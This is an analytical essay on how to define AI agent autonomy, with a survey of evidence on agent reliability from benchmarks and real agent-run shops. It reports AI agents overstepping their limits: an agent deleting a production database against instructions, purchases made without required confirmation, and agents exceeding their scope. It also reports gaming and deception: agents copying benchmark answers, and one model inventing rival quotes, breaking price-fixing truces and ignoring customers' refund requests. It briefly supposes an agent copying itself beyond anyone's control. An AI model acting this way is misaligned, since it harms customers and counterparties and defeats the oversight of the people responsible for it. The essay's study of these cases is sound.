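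Sometimes, though, a firm gains by letting the other side know exactly how far its agent will go. Hadfield and Koh cite Thomas Schelling's point that a principal can do better by sending a negotiator who is less desperate to reach agreement. If suppliers believe that the café's agent will walk away from any price above $200, they have no reason to hold out for $270. Predictability can also help two agents cooperate. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither cheated. Hadfield and Koh cite a result that programs able to read each other's source code can sustain cooperation even if they meet only once, since each can cooperate on condition that the other's code does the same. Today's language models are too opaque for anyone to read their intentions that way, so their counterparties would have to rely on stated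 limits and past records.

Firm limits on both sides can also prevent a sale that would have suited everyone. Suppose the cups cost the supplier $150 and are worth $250 to the cafés. If the cafés' agent never pays more than $170 and the supplier's agent never accepts less than $230, there is no sale, even though both agents behave exactly as their principals expected.

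## Six cases on which the definitions disagree

Remote Agent, the software that controlled NASA's Deep Space 1 probe in May 1999, counts as autonomous on most definitions. Its operators supplied high-level goals, and the software worked out the commands. When an electronics unit appeared to fail, the software rebooted it without help from the ground, according to the essay *Much Ado About Autonomy*. Remote Agent did well on absence, range and, at least for that fault, stress. It fell short only on self-government, because people at NASA had chosen its mission.

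The criteria disagree much more about these six cases:

- The *thermostat* turns on the heating when the temperature falls below a setting. A *limit order* is a similar device for buying shares. It instructs a broker to buy, say, 100 shares for no more than $50 each.
- The *payment script* sends the cafés' coffee supplier $400 on the first of every month.
- The *approved agent* is a capable purchasing agent, but the manager approves every order.
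- The *erratic agent* works unsupervised. On the bad Thursday it might buy milk as usual, split the cup order, or send money to a stranger.
- The *cautious agent* also works unsupervised, but if something looks wrong it holds the order and asks the manager.
- The *self-funding agent* earns its own running costs and chooses its own aims. It is hypothetical, and goes further than the self-sovereign agents of Qu and colleagues, which keep their developer's objective.

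| Case | Absence | Range | Self-government | Stress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat or limit order | High | Very low | None | Very high |
| Payment script | High | Very low | None | Very high |
| Approved agent | Low | High | Low | Unknown until tested alone |
| Erratic agent | High | Uncertain | Low | Low |
| Cautious agent | High on calm days, lower on bad ones | Middling | Low | High |
| Self-funding agent | High | Probably high | High | Unknown |

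The thermostat and the script score high on absence because they run for months without anyone touching them. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) allows for systems like these, which are autonomous but have no agency. Others would call them automated rather than autonomous. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) reports a distinction between automated AI, which follows its design or code, and autonomous AI, which makes decisions and learns from its environment.

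The approved agent scores low on absence but high on range, because it could handle most conditions alone if the firm let it. Feng and colleagues make a similar distinction between autonomy, which concerns asking for approval, and agency, which concerns changing the environment through tools. An agent can therefore gain agency while losing autonomy.

The criteria rank the erratic and cautious agents differently. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent with low autonomy as one that pauses for approval at frequent checkpoints. By that description, the cautious agent is less autonomous on Thursday than the erratic one, which never asks for approval. By the stress criterion, the cautious agent is far more autonomous. The range criterion could favor either agent, because the erratic one sometimes gets the cups by splitting the order, which counts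 as success only if the firm's goals don't include respecting the purpose of the $500 limit.

Only the self-funding agent does well on self-government. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes two senses of autonomy, being self-driven and being authentic, and its model of authentic autonomy doesn't require a system to be alive or conscious. The erratic agent is at most self-driven, because it carries on unprompted but its odd choices don't express values of its own.

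The self-funding agent's behaviour under stress is unknown partly because it has no principal to set its operating envelope, but it could set one for itself. If it announced a spending limit and kept to it under pressure, it would meet the stress criterion and come close to Kant's idea of obeying one's own law. Nobody could rely on the agent if it dropped the limit whenever keeping to it became expensive.

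### Why the thermostat comes out on top

Used alone, the stress criterion makes the simplest devices the most autonomous. However much the market moves, the limit order cannot pay more than $50 a share, or $5,000 in total. Thursday's false notice cannot affect the payment script, because the script cannot read messages. An agent built on a language model might act on the notice, so it can't score higher than the script on this criterion. The criterion also ranks a thermostat above the most capable purchasing agent, so it seems to be a flawed definition of autonomy.

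Both criteria count a thermostat as autonomous, but the stress criterion ranks it above an unsupervised purchasing agent, while the absence criterion ranks the two equally. Under the stress criterion, an agent may also become less autonomous as it learns to do more, because every new ability gives it another way to break a limit.

The obvious fix is to require discretion, so that the criterion applies only to systems that choose between actions based on the circumstances. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) uses a similar test in two stages. The first determines whether a system is an agent, and the second classifies agents by their relation to those in authority. A thermostat fails the first stage because it only compares the temperature with its setting and never weighs how much the situation matters, so the paper classes it as a delegated system rather than a delegated agent. The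 payment script would fail for the same reason. A program that picked suppliers at random would also fail, because its choices wouldn't depend on the circumstances.

Other classifications are less strict. Russell and Norvig divide agents into five kinds, and *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) gives the thermostat as a standard example of the simplest, a *simple reflex agent*, which applies fixed rules to what it currently senses. The next kind also has a simple internal model. Wooldridge and Jennings's full definition, which *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* quotes, lists initiative separately from autonomy, so a thermostat might be autonomous but lack initiative.

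Even if everyone accepted the discretion requirement, the predictability criterion would still favour the simplest system that meets it. Suppose one agent may buy only milk, from either of two suppliers, for delivery on a fixed day, so it has two possible orders. Another may choose among four products, five suppliers and three delivery days, which gives it 60. The milk agent has a little discretion and will probably be more predictable, so the criterion would favour it.

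A better repair also compares the agents' discretion. One agent would be more autonomous than another if it had at least as much discretion, was at least as predictable, and did better on at least one of the two. If both agents kept to their limits on 99% of bad days, the agent with 60 possible orders would be more autonomous. If that agent's rate fell to 97%, neither would be more autonomous than the other. This avoids the absurd ranking but leaves many pairs of agents unranked. It also brings the stress criterion closer to the range criterion, under which being able to do more already counts toward autonomy.

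### What a vigilant supervisor hides

The precise version of the stress criterion needs its condition of "no human intervention". Suppose the erratic agent tries to break a limit on 40 out of 100 bad days, once on each of those days. The firm assigns it a manager who checks every order and catches 95% of these attempts, so the agent breaks a limit on only two days. The cautious agent, working alone, breaks a limit on three days out of 100. The erratic agent would look more predictable if judged only by broken limits.

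The approved agent's clean record is the joint work of the agent and its manager. In the same way, a learner driver's year without an accident might be due to the learner or to an instructor with a second brake pedal. Testing the agent on simulated bad days, with nobody answering its requests for approval, would show how much of the record is due to the agent. The number of orders the manager refused is a weaker guide, since it doesn't show what the agent would have done next if nobody had stopped it.

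The stress criterion therefore depends on the absence criterion, because a tester has to know whether anyone intervened. But the condition concerns what the agent *would* do if nobody stepped in, so the manager doesn't have to leave. The approved agent might keep to its limits on every simulated day. If the stress criterion replaced the absence criterion, the firm would then have to call this agent highly autonomous even though the manager still approved every milk order, and hardly anyone uses the word that way.

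Another option is to call an agent autonomous only if nobody steps in and its behaviour stays predictable. This classifies the approved agent sensibly, but under it the erratic agent is not autonomous, even though it works entirely alone. "Not autonomous" could then mean either that the manager approves everything or that the agent is out of control, and someone investigating a loss would need to know which. The firm learns more by recording the two facts separately. The stress criterion is better understood as a supplement to the absence criterion than as a replacement for it.

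### Persuasive definition and conceptual engineering

A critic could say that the stress criterion applies an admired word to something else, which the philosopher Charles Stevenson called a *persuasive definition* in 1938. Such a definition changes what a familiar word describes but keeps the word's emotional force, so that people redirect their approval or disapproval.

CNRS's *Definition (4): Persuasive Definition* retells Stevenson's example of two people discussing a mutual friend. One points out the friend's poor education and few literary references, and concludes he lacks culture. The other praises his imagination and originality, and says he has a deeper culture than many better-educated people. By changing what "culture" means, the second speaker gives the friend the approval that goes with the word.

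A company selling purchasing agents could do something similar. Many customers like the word "autonomous" because they expect the product to save them work. If the company defined "true autonomy" as keeping to limits, it could apply the word to an agent that asked about every third order and saved them much less work than they expected. The philosopher Richard Robinson called persuasive definition "at best a mistake and at worst a lie", because people change what they value while believing they are correcting their knowledge of the facts. Pruś and Aberdein (2022), in *Is Every Definition Persuasive?*, contrast his view with that of Douglas Walton, who treated such definitions as arguments that people can assess like any others.

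Walton's view is fairer, because people who defend the traditional meaning are also trying to persuade. As CNRS points out, the first speaker uses the old definition of culture to exclude the friend, just as the second uses a new one to include him. Pruś and Aberdein call a definition persuasive if someone uses it to support a claim in a discussion and the term has an alternative definition. By that standard, the absence criterion is also persuasive when writers use it to argue against fully autonomous agents.

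"Autonomous" is praise on a product page but often a warning in writing about AI safety. If the word came to mean "predictable under stress", those warnings would no longer make sense, even though unsupervised agents would be as risky as before. This seems a more serious problem with the new definition than any undeserved praise for a shopping agent.

The case for revising the word "autonomous" comes from *conceptual engineering*, which Chalmers (2020), in *What is Conceptual Engineering and What Should It Be?*, defines as designing, implementing and evaluating concepts. Cappelen and Plunkett, in *A Guided Tour of Conceptual Engineering and Conceptual Ethics*, raise the possibility that some inherited concepts could serve current purposes better. Thomasson (2021) adopts other philosophers' view that people may be revising concepts all the time without realising it. *The Ethics of Advanced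 AI Assistants* (2024) applies conceptual engineering to the term "AI assistant" because people use it loosely and it may not refer to a single, stable concept. "Autonomous" is a much older word, but people already use it in several senses, so a revision would not overturn a settled meaning.

*Persuasive Definition* (Aberdein, 1998) proposes a test for whether a redefinition is a good one. People who redefine a word should make clear which theory they are relying on, justify the new definition by it, preserve some core of the old meaning, and explain why they don't coin a new word instead. Someone who defends the stress criterion can meet most of these requirements by stating the operating envelope and explaining why behaviour under stress matters. The condition "no human intervention" preserves a core of the old meaning. Without it, the criterion would be little more than a definition of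 reliability.

It is harder to explain why the criterion needs the word "autonomous". The best argument comes from Chalmers, who notes that words have power and that a new term may not attract as much interest as a familiar one. He and Andy Clark had argued that information in a man's notebook could count as one of his beliefs. They kept the word "belief" instead of inventing "e-belief" because they thought such information played the most important roles of belief. For this argument to work here, predictability under stress would have to play the most important roles of autonomy. It plays one of them by helping a firm decide when to leave an agent alone, but we can't learn from it who was watching when the money left the account. The phrase "predictable under stress" is also already clear.

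### Describing, assigning responsibility and granting permission

*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) explains how to choose between definitions by identifying the purposes a concept should serve and then redesigning it to serve them. For autonomy, the main purposes are to describe agents, assign responsibility for what they do, and decide what to permit. No single criterion is best for all three.

The absence criterion is the natural way to describe an agent to a buyer who wants to know how much work the manager will have to do. The range criterion is better if the buyer wants to know which problems the agent can solve. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel warn that without gradations of autonomy, the same rules could apply to very different agents, creating needless barriers for some and leaving dangerous gaps for others.

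The choice of measure matters as much as the choice of definition. *Measuring the right thing* (2025) argues that choosing a metric for a concept is a form of conceptual engineering. Lassiter and Bent report that most evaluations of agents' autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. The approved agent could score very well on such a benchmark without ever placing an order by itself.

The absence criterion is again the most useful for assigning responsibility, because people need to know who could have stepped in. Research on blame also benefits from separating autonomy from performance. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) varied an AI's autonomy between scenarios while keeping its efficacy, generality and goal complexity the same.

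The self-government criterion matters if someone suggests that the agent itself is responsible. *Much Ado About Autonomy* rejects that idea, citing a 1979 IBM training slide about computers and accountability, and argues that any system whose decisions have consequences needs an accountable owner. It accepts *loose* autonomy, in which people set the objectives and delegate the work, but opposes *strict* autonomy, in which an agent sets its own objectives and acts on its own authority. Of the six cases, only the self-funding agent is autonomous in the strict sense, and it might have no accountable owner even if it behaved predictably.

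The stress criterion is most useful for deciding whether to let an agent act without approval. The café firm needs to know how its agent will behave under stress before the firm stops approving orders itself.

### Predictability as a condition for autonomy

These different purposes suggest a compromise in which autonomy means working without human intervention, and predictability under stress is a condition for granting it. Similarly, a learner has to pass a driving test before being allowed to drive alone, but driving alone is not the same as passing the test, since an unlicensed driver can do it too.

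The compromise handles the cases well. It makes sense for a thermostat to come first on a list of things that people can safely leave alone. The erratic agent is autonomous, but the firm should not have given it that autonomy. The approved agent has little autonomy but may deserve more if it does well in trials without the manager. The compromise also avoids Stevenson's charge, because it doesn't change the meaning of any word. Whether agents that work alone are reliable remains a question we can investigate.

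How predictable an agent has to be should depend on how much damage it can do. Okoone recommends giving agents wider discretion when their actions are cheap, easy to observe and easy to reverse. In its example, a research agent may spend up to $10 on a task and no more than $2 with any one provider. Even if the agent wasted everything, the firm would lose only $10 per task. An agent with a 1% chance of losing $20,000 on a bad day has an expected loss of $200 on each such day. The firm could reasonably let an erratic agent spend $10 without supervision but not let a much more predictable agent spend $20,000 that way.

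If defenders of the stress view accept the compromise, they keep all of its practical advice about limits, trials and reduced authority, but they give up their definition of "autonomous". A company could then truthfully call the erratic agent autonomous, and some customers would take that as a recommendation. Defenders could reasonably dislike this result, but a new definition would be a poor way to prevent it, because customers who had never heard of it could still misunderstand the word. Publishing the agent's limits and test results would help those customers more.

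They also lose the idea that an agent's autonomy doesn't depend on the firm's decision. On the stress view, an agent whose orders the firm approves is already autonomous if it would keep to its limits without approval. Under the compromise, the firm grants autonomy and can withdraw it by asking to approve each order again. This seems right for a purchasing agent, since the firm's decision changes who controls the spending. It suits the self-funding agent less well, because once such an agent has copied itself to other people's computers, perhaps nobody can put it back under approval. A condition for granting autonomy is useful only while someone can still refuse, so people would have to apply it before they built or released such an agent.

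## Whether agents that work alone are reliable

If a firm should let an agent work alone only when it behaves predictably under stress, it matters how many of today's agents do. The broadest evidence comes from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton University study that tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026.

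They object to judging agents by an average success rate alone. Two purchasing agents might both get 80% of orders right, but one always fails with the same awkward supplier while the other fails at random. The café firm could give the awkward supplier's orders to a person, but it could do little about random failures. An average also counts all failures equally, whether the agent misspells a delivery note or empties a bank account.

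The study used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, handle files and reason through several steps. In τ-bench, the agent works in airline customer service, where it can issue refunds and change or cancel bookings for a simulated customer. Rabanser and colleagues kept 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier research had found errors in the other 24. No supervisor approves the agent's actions in either benchmark, so the results describe agents working alone.

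Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the format of the data, for instance from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM". After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100. Another language model, GPT-4o, read the logs to find broken rules and rate the harm. From all this they calculated twelve measures in four groups:

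| Dimension | Measures | What the café firm would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes, mix of actions, order of actions, resources used | Whether the same order goes the same way each time, at a similar cost |
| Robustness | Tool faults, changed data formats, reworded instructions | Whether small disruptions make the agent fail |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score | Whether the agent's stated confidence is a good guide to its success |
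| Safety | Compliance, severity of harm | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how badly |

Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability to get an overall reliability score. "Predictability" here means only how well an agent forecasts its own success, which is narrower than its meaning in the stress criterion. They report safety separately because an average could hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

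### What a 90% success rate is worth

If an agent succeeds 90% of the time and each attempt is independent, its chance of succeeding eight times in a row is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. To have a 90% chance of eight successes in a row, it would need to succeed about 98.7% of the time. The café's agent places six orders on an ordinary day, or 132 in a month of 22 days. Even with a 99% success rate per order, it would have only about a 27% chance of getting through the month without a mistake.

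Real attempts are rarely independent. If an agent always succeeds on nine kinds of order and always fails on a tenth, it will succeed eight times in a row on 90% of the kinds. In Visa's shopping benchmark, models passed 57.2% of runs. If the attempts had been independent, models would have passed three in a row about 19% of the time, but they did so 34.2% of the time, probably because some tasks were much easier than others.

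A firm that demands a higher success rate must also hand over shorter tasks. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures this with a *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes with a given probability. Length is measured by the time a skilled person would need. In late 2025, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. A firm that wanted four successes in five would therefore have to keep to tasks less than a tenth as long as those it could assign if it tolerated failure half the time.

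The large gap between the two horizons is more informative than either figure, because the exact figures are uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval for the 50% horizon ran from under two hours to more than 20. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the same model at 320 minutes, and a correction in March cut the values of recent models by up to 20%. METR also calls estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Those tasks are mostly about software, so the café firm can't use them to judge how long an agent can buy supplies alone.

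To score robustness, Rabanser and colleagues divide an agent's accuracy under disruption by its normal accuracy and cap the result at 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 60% when tools fail scores 0.75. An agent that is 40% accurate with or without faults scores a perfect 1, although it is always less accurate than the first agent. The score measures only how much performance drops, so a firm also has to look at the accuracy itself.

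The measure of outcome consistency was wrong when the study first appeared in February 2026. The formula, which Princeton University's *Methodology* sets out, compared the variation between runs with the largest variation possible at that success rate:

consistency = 1 − s² / (p(1 − p))

Here p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded at a task, and s² is the sample variance, which divides by one less than the number of runs. When every result is a pass or a fail, s² over K runs equals p(1 − p) × K/(K − 1). With five runs and mixed results, the fraction in the formula is therefore always 5/4 and the score is −0.25, which the software raised to 0. If all five runs agreed, the score was 1. The score therefore showed only whether all the runs agreed, so four successes out of five counted as no more consistent than three.

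After four readers pointed out the mistake, the researchers replaced the formula with (2p − 1)², as Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains.

| Successes in five runs | February score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 or 1 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 3 or 2 | 0 | 0.04 |

An agent that fails every time still gets a perfect score under the corrected version. This is reasonable for a measure of consistency, but a buyer could easily misread the score.

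### Two years of new models

Over the 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that consistent behaviour may be easier in τ-bench, where the agent has a fixed set of tools, than on the open web. A purchasing agent that orders through one supplier's system is more like the τ-bench agent, while one that searches the internet for cups is more like the GAIA agent.

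Consistency was among the weakest areas. Agents that could solve a task often didn't solve it every time. They tended to choose the same kinds of action on each attempt but in a different order, and the amount of computing they used varied a lot, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers attribute this to larger models being able to find more ways to solve a task, which makes their runs differ more.

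In tests of robustness, most models scored near the maximum when tools broke or data formats changed, but some did noticeably worse when the same instruction was reworded. An agent that orders supplies for a café might therefore recover when a supplier's website times out, then buy the wrong thing because a message said "AM" instead of "morning". The tests covered only some of the changes an agent meets in practice, so the near-perfect scores for faults don't show that agents can handle every fault.

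The results for predictability were mixed. Recent models are better *calibrated*, meaning their stated confidence is closer to their actual success rate. *Discrimination*, which is whether an agent's confidence is higher when it is right than when it is wrong, improved on τ-bench but stagnated or got worse on GAIA. If the café's agent gets 70% of its orders right and reports 70% confidence in each one, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help the manager decide which orders to check.

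Safety improved most clearly, with the newest models breaking far fewer rules. On τ-bench, every model's most common violation involved money, such as refunding or charging the wrong amount. Serious violations were rare, but this is the weakness the café firm would least want, because a purchasing agent handles money all day.

The researchers found the same pattern when they added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 for the final version of the paper, presented at the ICML conference in 2026. All four were noticeably more accurate than earlier models. But on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors, according to Princeton University.

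The final version also closed several loopholes. One file that agents could open contained the correct answers to GAIA's questions, and in many runs the agent went straight to an online copy of the answers. A related project, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), found agents searching for a benchmark online instead of solving the task, and misusing credit cards in simulated flight bookings. An agent that copies an answer or pays with the wrong card can still finish the task, so a success rate alone would not reveal either problem.

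The study tests only part of the stress criterion. It covers natural variation and accidental faults, but not deliberate attacks, scarcity or sudden price rises. An agent with a high robustness score might therefore cope with a frozen price feed and still accept the seller's false notice about a new bank account. The researchers used only one software set-up per benchmark and relied on a language model to judge safety. They also switched off the deliberate randomness in the models' output where they could, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent.

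### Agents that run shops

Running a shop tests an agent for much longer than handling a refund does, and an early mistake can affect everything that follows. In February 2025, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, the founders of the start-up Andon Labs, published Vending-Bench, a test in which an agent manages a simulated vending machine by ordering stock, setting prices and paying daily fees. According to Steel.dev's *Specialized agent benchmark*, two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet once emailed the FBI to report an ongoing financial cybercrime, according to the French article *Andon Labs lance Pion*.

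The current version lasts for a simulated year and starts with $500. It adds dishonest suppliers, late or failed deliveries, and customers who demand refunds, as Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes. It therefore covers more kinds of stress than the Princeton study, including hostile counterparties, though the score is simply the money the agent has at the end. In September 2026, the leaderboard in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* had these models at the top, with averages over five runs:

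| Model | Average final balance | ± range | Range as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $1,074 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | $2,094 | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | $1,181 | 11% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | $1,338 | 14% |
| Grok 4.6 | $9,047 | $1,604 | 18% |

Progress has been fast. Futurism reported that early in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 led with just over $8,000, and Gemini 3 Pro had just under $5,500. Even so, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the simulated year, around four times as much as GPT-6 Astra earned.

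The last column is a better measure of reliability than the average. GPT-6 Astra had the highest balance and the smallest relative range, which suggests that profit and consistency can rise together. But Opus 5 earned slightly more than Opus 4.7 and varied much more. With only five runs for each model, one unusual run could explain this difference.

Agents have run real shops less smoothly. In 2025, Andon Labs and Anthropic's Project Vend put Claude in charge of a vending machine in Anthropic's offices. Early models gave products away, refused good deals and made up physical objects, according to *Andon Labs lance Pion*. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counted seven machines with more than $14,000 in sales and over 500 human users. Futurism also describes an agent that started with $1,000 and went broke buying items including a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live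 fish.

Project Vend became profitable in its second phase, and Anthropic attributed this mainly to better procedures and tools. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, the developers gave the agent a customer database, stock lists with purchase prices, and a web browser. It now had to research and calculate each price instead of guessing. A separate agent sold T-shirts and stress balls at margins above 40%. This supports the idea that better procedures and tools can make an agent more reliable, although the experiment wasn't designed to separate their effect from that of newer models.

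In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and instructions to make a profit. Luna chose the products, set the prices, hired staff and planned their shifts. After about five months, a little over $60,000 remained. The shop had taken in around $20,000, roughly what the lab paid Anthropic for the model, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). Luna set a price of $48 for a history book that normally sells for $25.

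Luna had more trouble with staff lateness than with any dramatic shock. It wrote an attendance policy and later lost track of it. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that one employee came late to 17 of 23 shifts, and that Luna recommended dismissal only after the lab told it to search its memory for existing policies. In July, another employee opened the shop 91 minutes late, and Luna recorded no issue. An agent running a café might similarly remember its spending limit one day and lose track of it a month later, without any fault or attack.

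People also contributed to Luna's record. A monitoring system compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts the lab, which etailment says stepped in several times because Luna didn't reliably follow employment law. Without those interventions, the results might have been worse. The shop shows how far an agent can run a business with help available, but the builders of a fully autonomous company would need to know how far it can do so alone.

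In the newest of these tests, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents invent real businesses and try to make as much profit as possible. Eight of the online shops on its page, which sell things like last-minute translations and funeral programmes, had between them made 11 sales and lost $1,142. These are early results and new businesses often lose money, so they show little about how well the agents will eventually do. They are still a useful contrast with the simulated balances, because an agent running a real business has to find the customers that a simulation supplies.

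### Agents that deal with other agents

Competition can also put pressure on an agent. In Vending-Bench Arena, where several agents run competing vending machines, some have responded with deception and price-fixing. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 invented rival quotes when bargaining with suppliers. It also joined or proposed price agreements and then broke 11 truces across all its runs, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi. At one point it recognised that fixing prices could be illegal under US law, but it later moved towards similar arrangements.

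The agents also treated customers very differently. Over six runs, Opus 5 refunded $8.54, according to TechRepublic. GPT-5.6 Sol refunded $655 and still won. In one run, Opus 5 decided not to answer customers' refund emails, on the grounds that this saved money and carried no clear penalty. A firm that judged these agents by profit alone would miss this behaviour, and might be liable for it.

People have no reason to correct an agent if they can't tell that it got them a poor deal. In April 2026, Anthropic ran an internal marketplace in which Claude negotiated for 69 employees with real money and no human intervention. The agents made 186 deals for goods worth about $4,000 in total, according to *Andon Labs lance Pion*. Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel and found clear differences in performance and price, but the participants didn't detect them. The stress was mild, since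 colleagues were trading small items with each other.

Microsoft's simulated marketplace was a harsher test, and agents there proved open to manipulation. The results of the two experiments are compatible, because an agent may trade smoothly with honest colleagues and still be deceived by a dishonest seller.

Investment funds put agents under a different kind of stress, because each investor's best choice depends on what the others do. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Does artificial intelligence pose a threat to financial stability?* (2025) describes an experiment in which AI agents replaced the investors in a mutual fund. Each agent could take its money out early for a smaller, guaranteed payment or stay for a possibly larger one. When many leave early, the fund has to sell assets at a cost, and those who stay get less.

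Suppose leaving pays $100, while staying pays $110 minus $4 for every investor who leaves. Those who stay receive $102 if two investors leave, but only $98 if three do. An investor who expects three others to leave should therefore leave too, even if the fund's investments are sound. The researchers called the fund *fragile* when agents left without a good economic reason.

The researchers compared Q-learning agents, which learned by trial and error over many simulated rounds, with language-model agents, which read a description of the game and reasoned about it. They varied whether the agents knew the state of the economy and whether the final payment was safe or risky. The Q-learning agents left too early, especially under uncertainty, which in theory should have made no difference. The language-model agents stayed closer to what economic theory recommends, but they formed different expectations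 and often made different choices in the same situation.

Sophia Kazinnik, one of the researchers, describes this as a trade-off between stability and predictability. The Q-learning agents moved together, which made the group easier to predict, but they often left the fund together, which was bad for it. The language-model agents were harder to predict but better for the fund. If a fund's operating envelope ruled out leaving without a good economic reason, the language-model agents would also do better on the stress criterion.

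Kazinnik also found that clear and consistent information made the language-model agents' decisions more stable. On a day like the café's Thursday, with a stale price feed and a false notice, an agent's information is neither clear nor consistent. The study looked at only one game, though, so its results may not carry over to shopping.

### A deleted database and a box of eggs

Two accidents from 2025 involved no unusual pressure. In July, a Replit coding agent deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. Earlier that year, OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 on a dozen eggs for the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler without getting the required confirmation.

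The losses were very different in size, but both agents crossed a boundary that people had set. The egg purchase was far too small for a limit like the café firm's $500 to stop it, but a payment system that refused any order without the customer's confirmation would have. For the database, the firm could have denied the agent permission to delete anything, whatever its instructions said.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that their measures could have warned of such failures. Compliance tests would check whether an agent makes purchases without confirmation, and rewording an instruction such as "do not delete the database" would show whether the agent still obeys it. This is plausible, but they make the argument with hindsight, and a test with a few hundred runs can easily miss a failure that happens once in 10,000.

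Such failures have continued with newer models. In 2026, AI developers reported several cases of agents exceeding their authorised scope, and OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it did not reliably stay within its scope in internal tests, according to Reuters.

### Whether more capable agents are more reliable

The Princeton leaderboard contains enough data to check the link between capability and reliability directly. Across its 15 agents, accuracy and overall reliability have a correlation of about 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. More accurate agents are clearly more reliable by this measure. The increase is gradual, with ten extra percentage points of accuracy going with about 0.03 more on the reliability scale, which runs from 0 to 1. Comparing the five most accurate agents with the five least accurate shows where the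 increase comes from:

| Average score | Five least accurate | Five most accurate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 33% | 77% | 44 points |
| Consistency | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| Robustness | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Predictability | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| Overall reliability | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.12 |

About 70% of the difference in overall reliability comes from predictability, and part of that is due to how predictability is scored. The measure is the Brier score, which is 1 minus the average squared gap between an agent's confidence and the result, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. If an agent always claims to be certain of success, its score equals its accuracy. Its predictability would rise by 0.44 if its accuracy rose from 33% to 77%, even if it got no better at recognizing when it is likely to fail.

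Discrimination is a better measure of how well an agent identifies its own likely failures, because an agent can't raise it just by succeeding more often. The most accurate agent on the leaderboard succeeds 80% of the time but scores only 0.54 on discrimination, where 0.5 is no better than chance. If the café firm asked it to flag orders likely to go wrong, the flags would be almost useless.

The small difference in consistency between the two groups may understate how much steadier the better agents are on tasks they can do, because an agent that fails regularly also counts as consistent. For example, the least accurate agent succeeds only 16.7% of the time, but its regular failures give it an outcome consistency score of 0.80, higher than ten of the other agents.

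Robustness has a similar problem at the top of the scale, where even the least accurate agents average 0.90 and better ones have little room to improve. The finding that reliability lags behind accuracy therefore depends partly on robustness tests that were too easy. With harsher faults, the newest models might show a bigger advantage or fail as often as the old ones.

Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent with perfect accuracy would also be perfectly consistent, but they argue that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. For example, two agents on the leaderboard have accuracy of 79.0% and 79.1%, but their consistency scores are 0.84 and 0.78.

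Evidence from the shops is weaker but suggests that doing a job well differs from doing it within limits. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 did worse than earlier models but behaved better, though it still took part in some price-fixing, less than they had. Opus 5 then earned more and broke its truces. Petersson also says that more ruthless models have been more profitable in the company's tests. In the Princeton tests, by contrast, the most capable models from each company broke the fewest rules. The results probably differ because τ-bench gives the agent explicit policies to follow, while Vending-Bench rewards it only for money. If so, the café firm should not expect a more capable agent to respect limits that nobody has stated.

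Both lines of evidence compare models that differ in many ways, such as age, size and training, so they can show that reliability tends to rise with capability on some measures, but not that capability causes the rise. The data also don't show whether working alone makes an agent less reliable. Testing this would require giving the same model the same tasks with and without a supervisor, and counting both the errors the supervisor prevented and those the supervisor introduced.

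## What human approvals and interruptions show about autonomy and reliability

Few experiments compare the same agent with and without a supervisor, but companies have records of how often people approve, correct and stop their agents. The best records come from programming, where agents spread first. These records help answer whether the number of human interventions measures an agent's autonomy, and whether oversight makes an agent more reliable under stress.

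### Anthropic's records of its own agents

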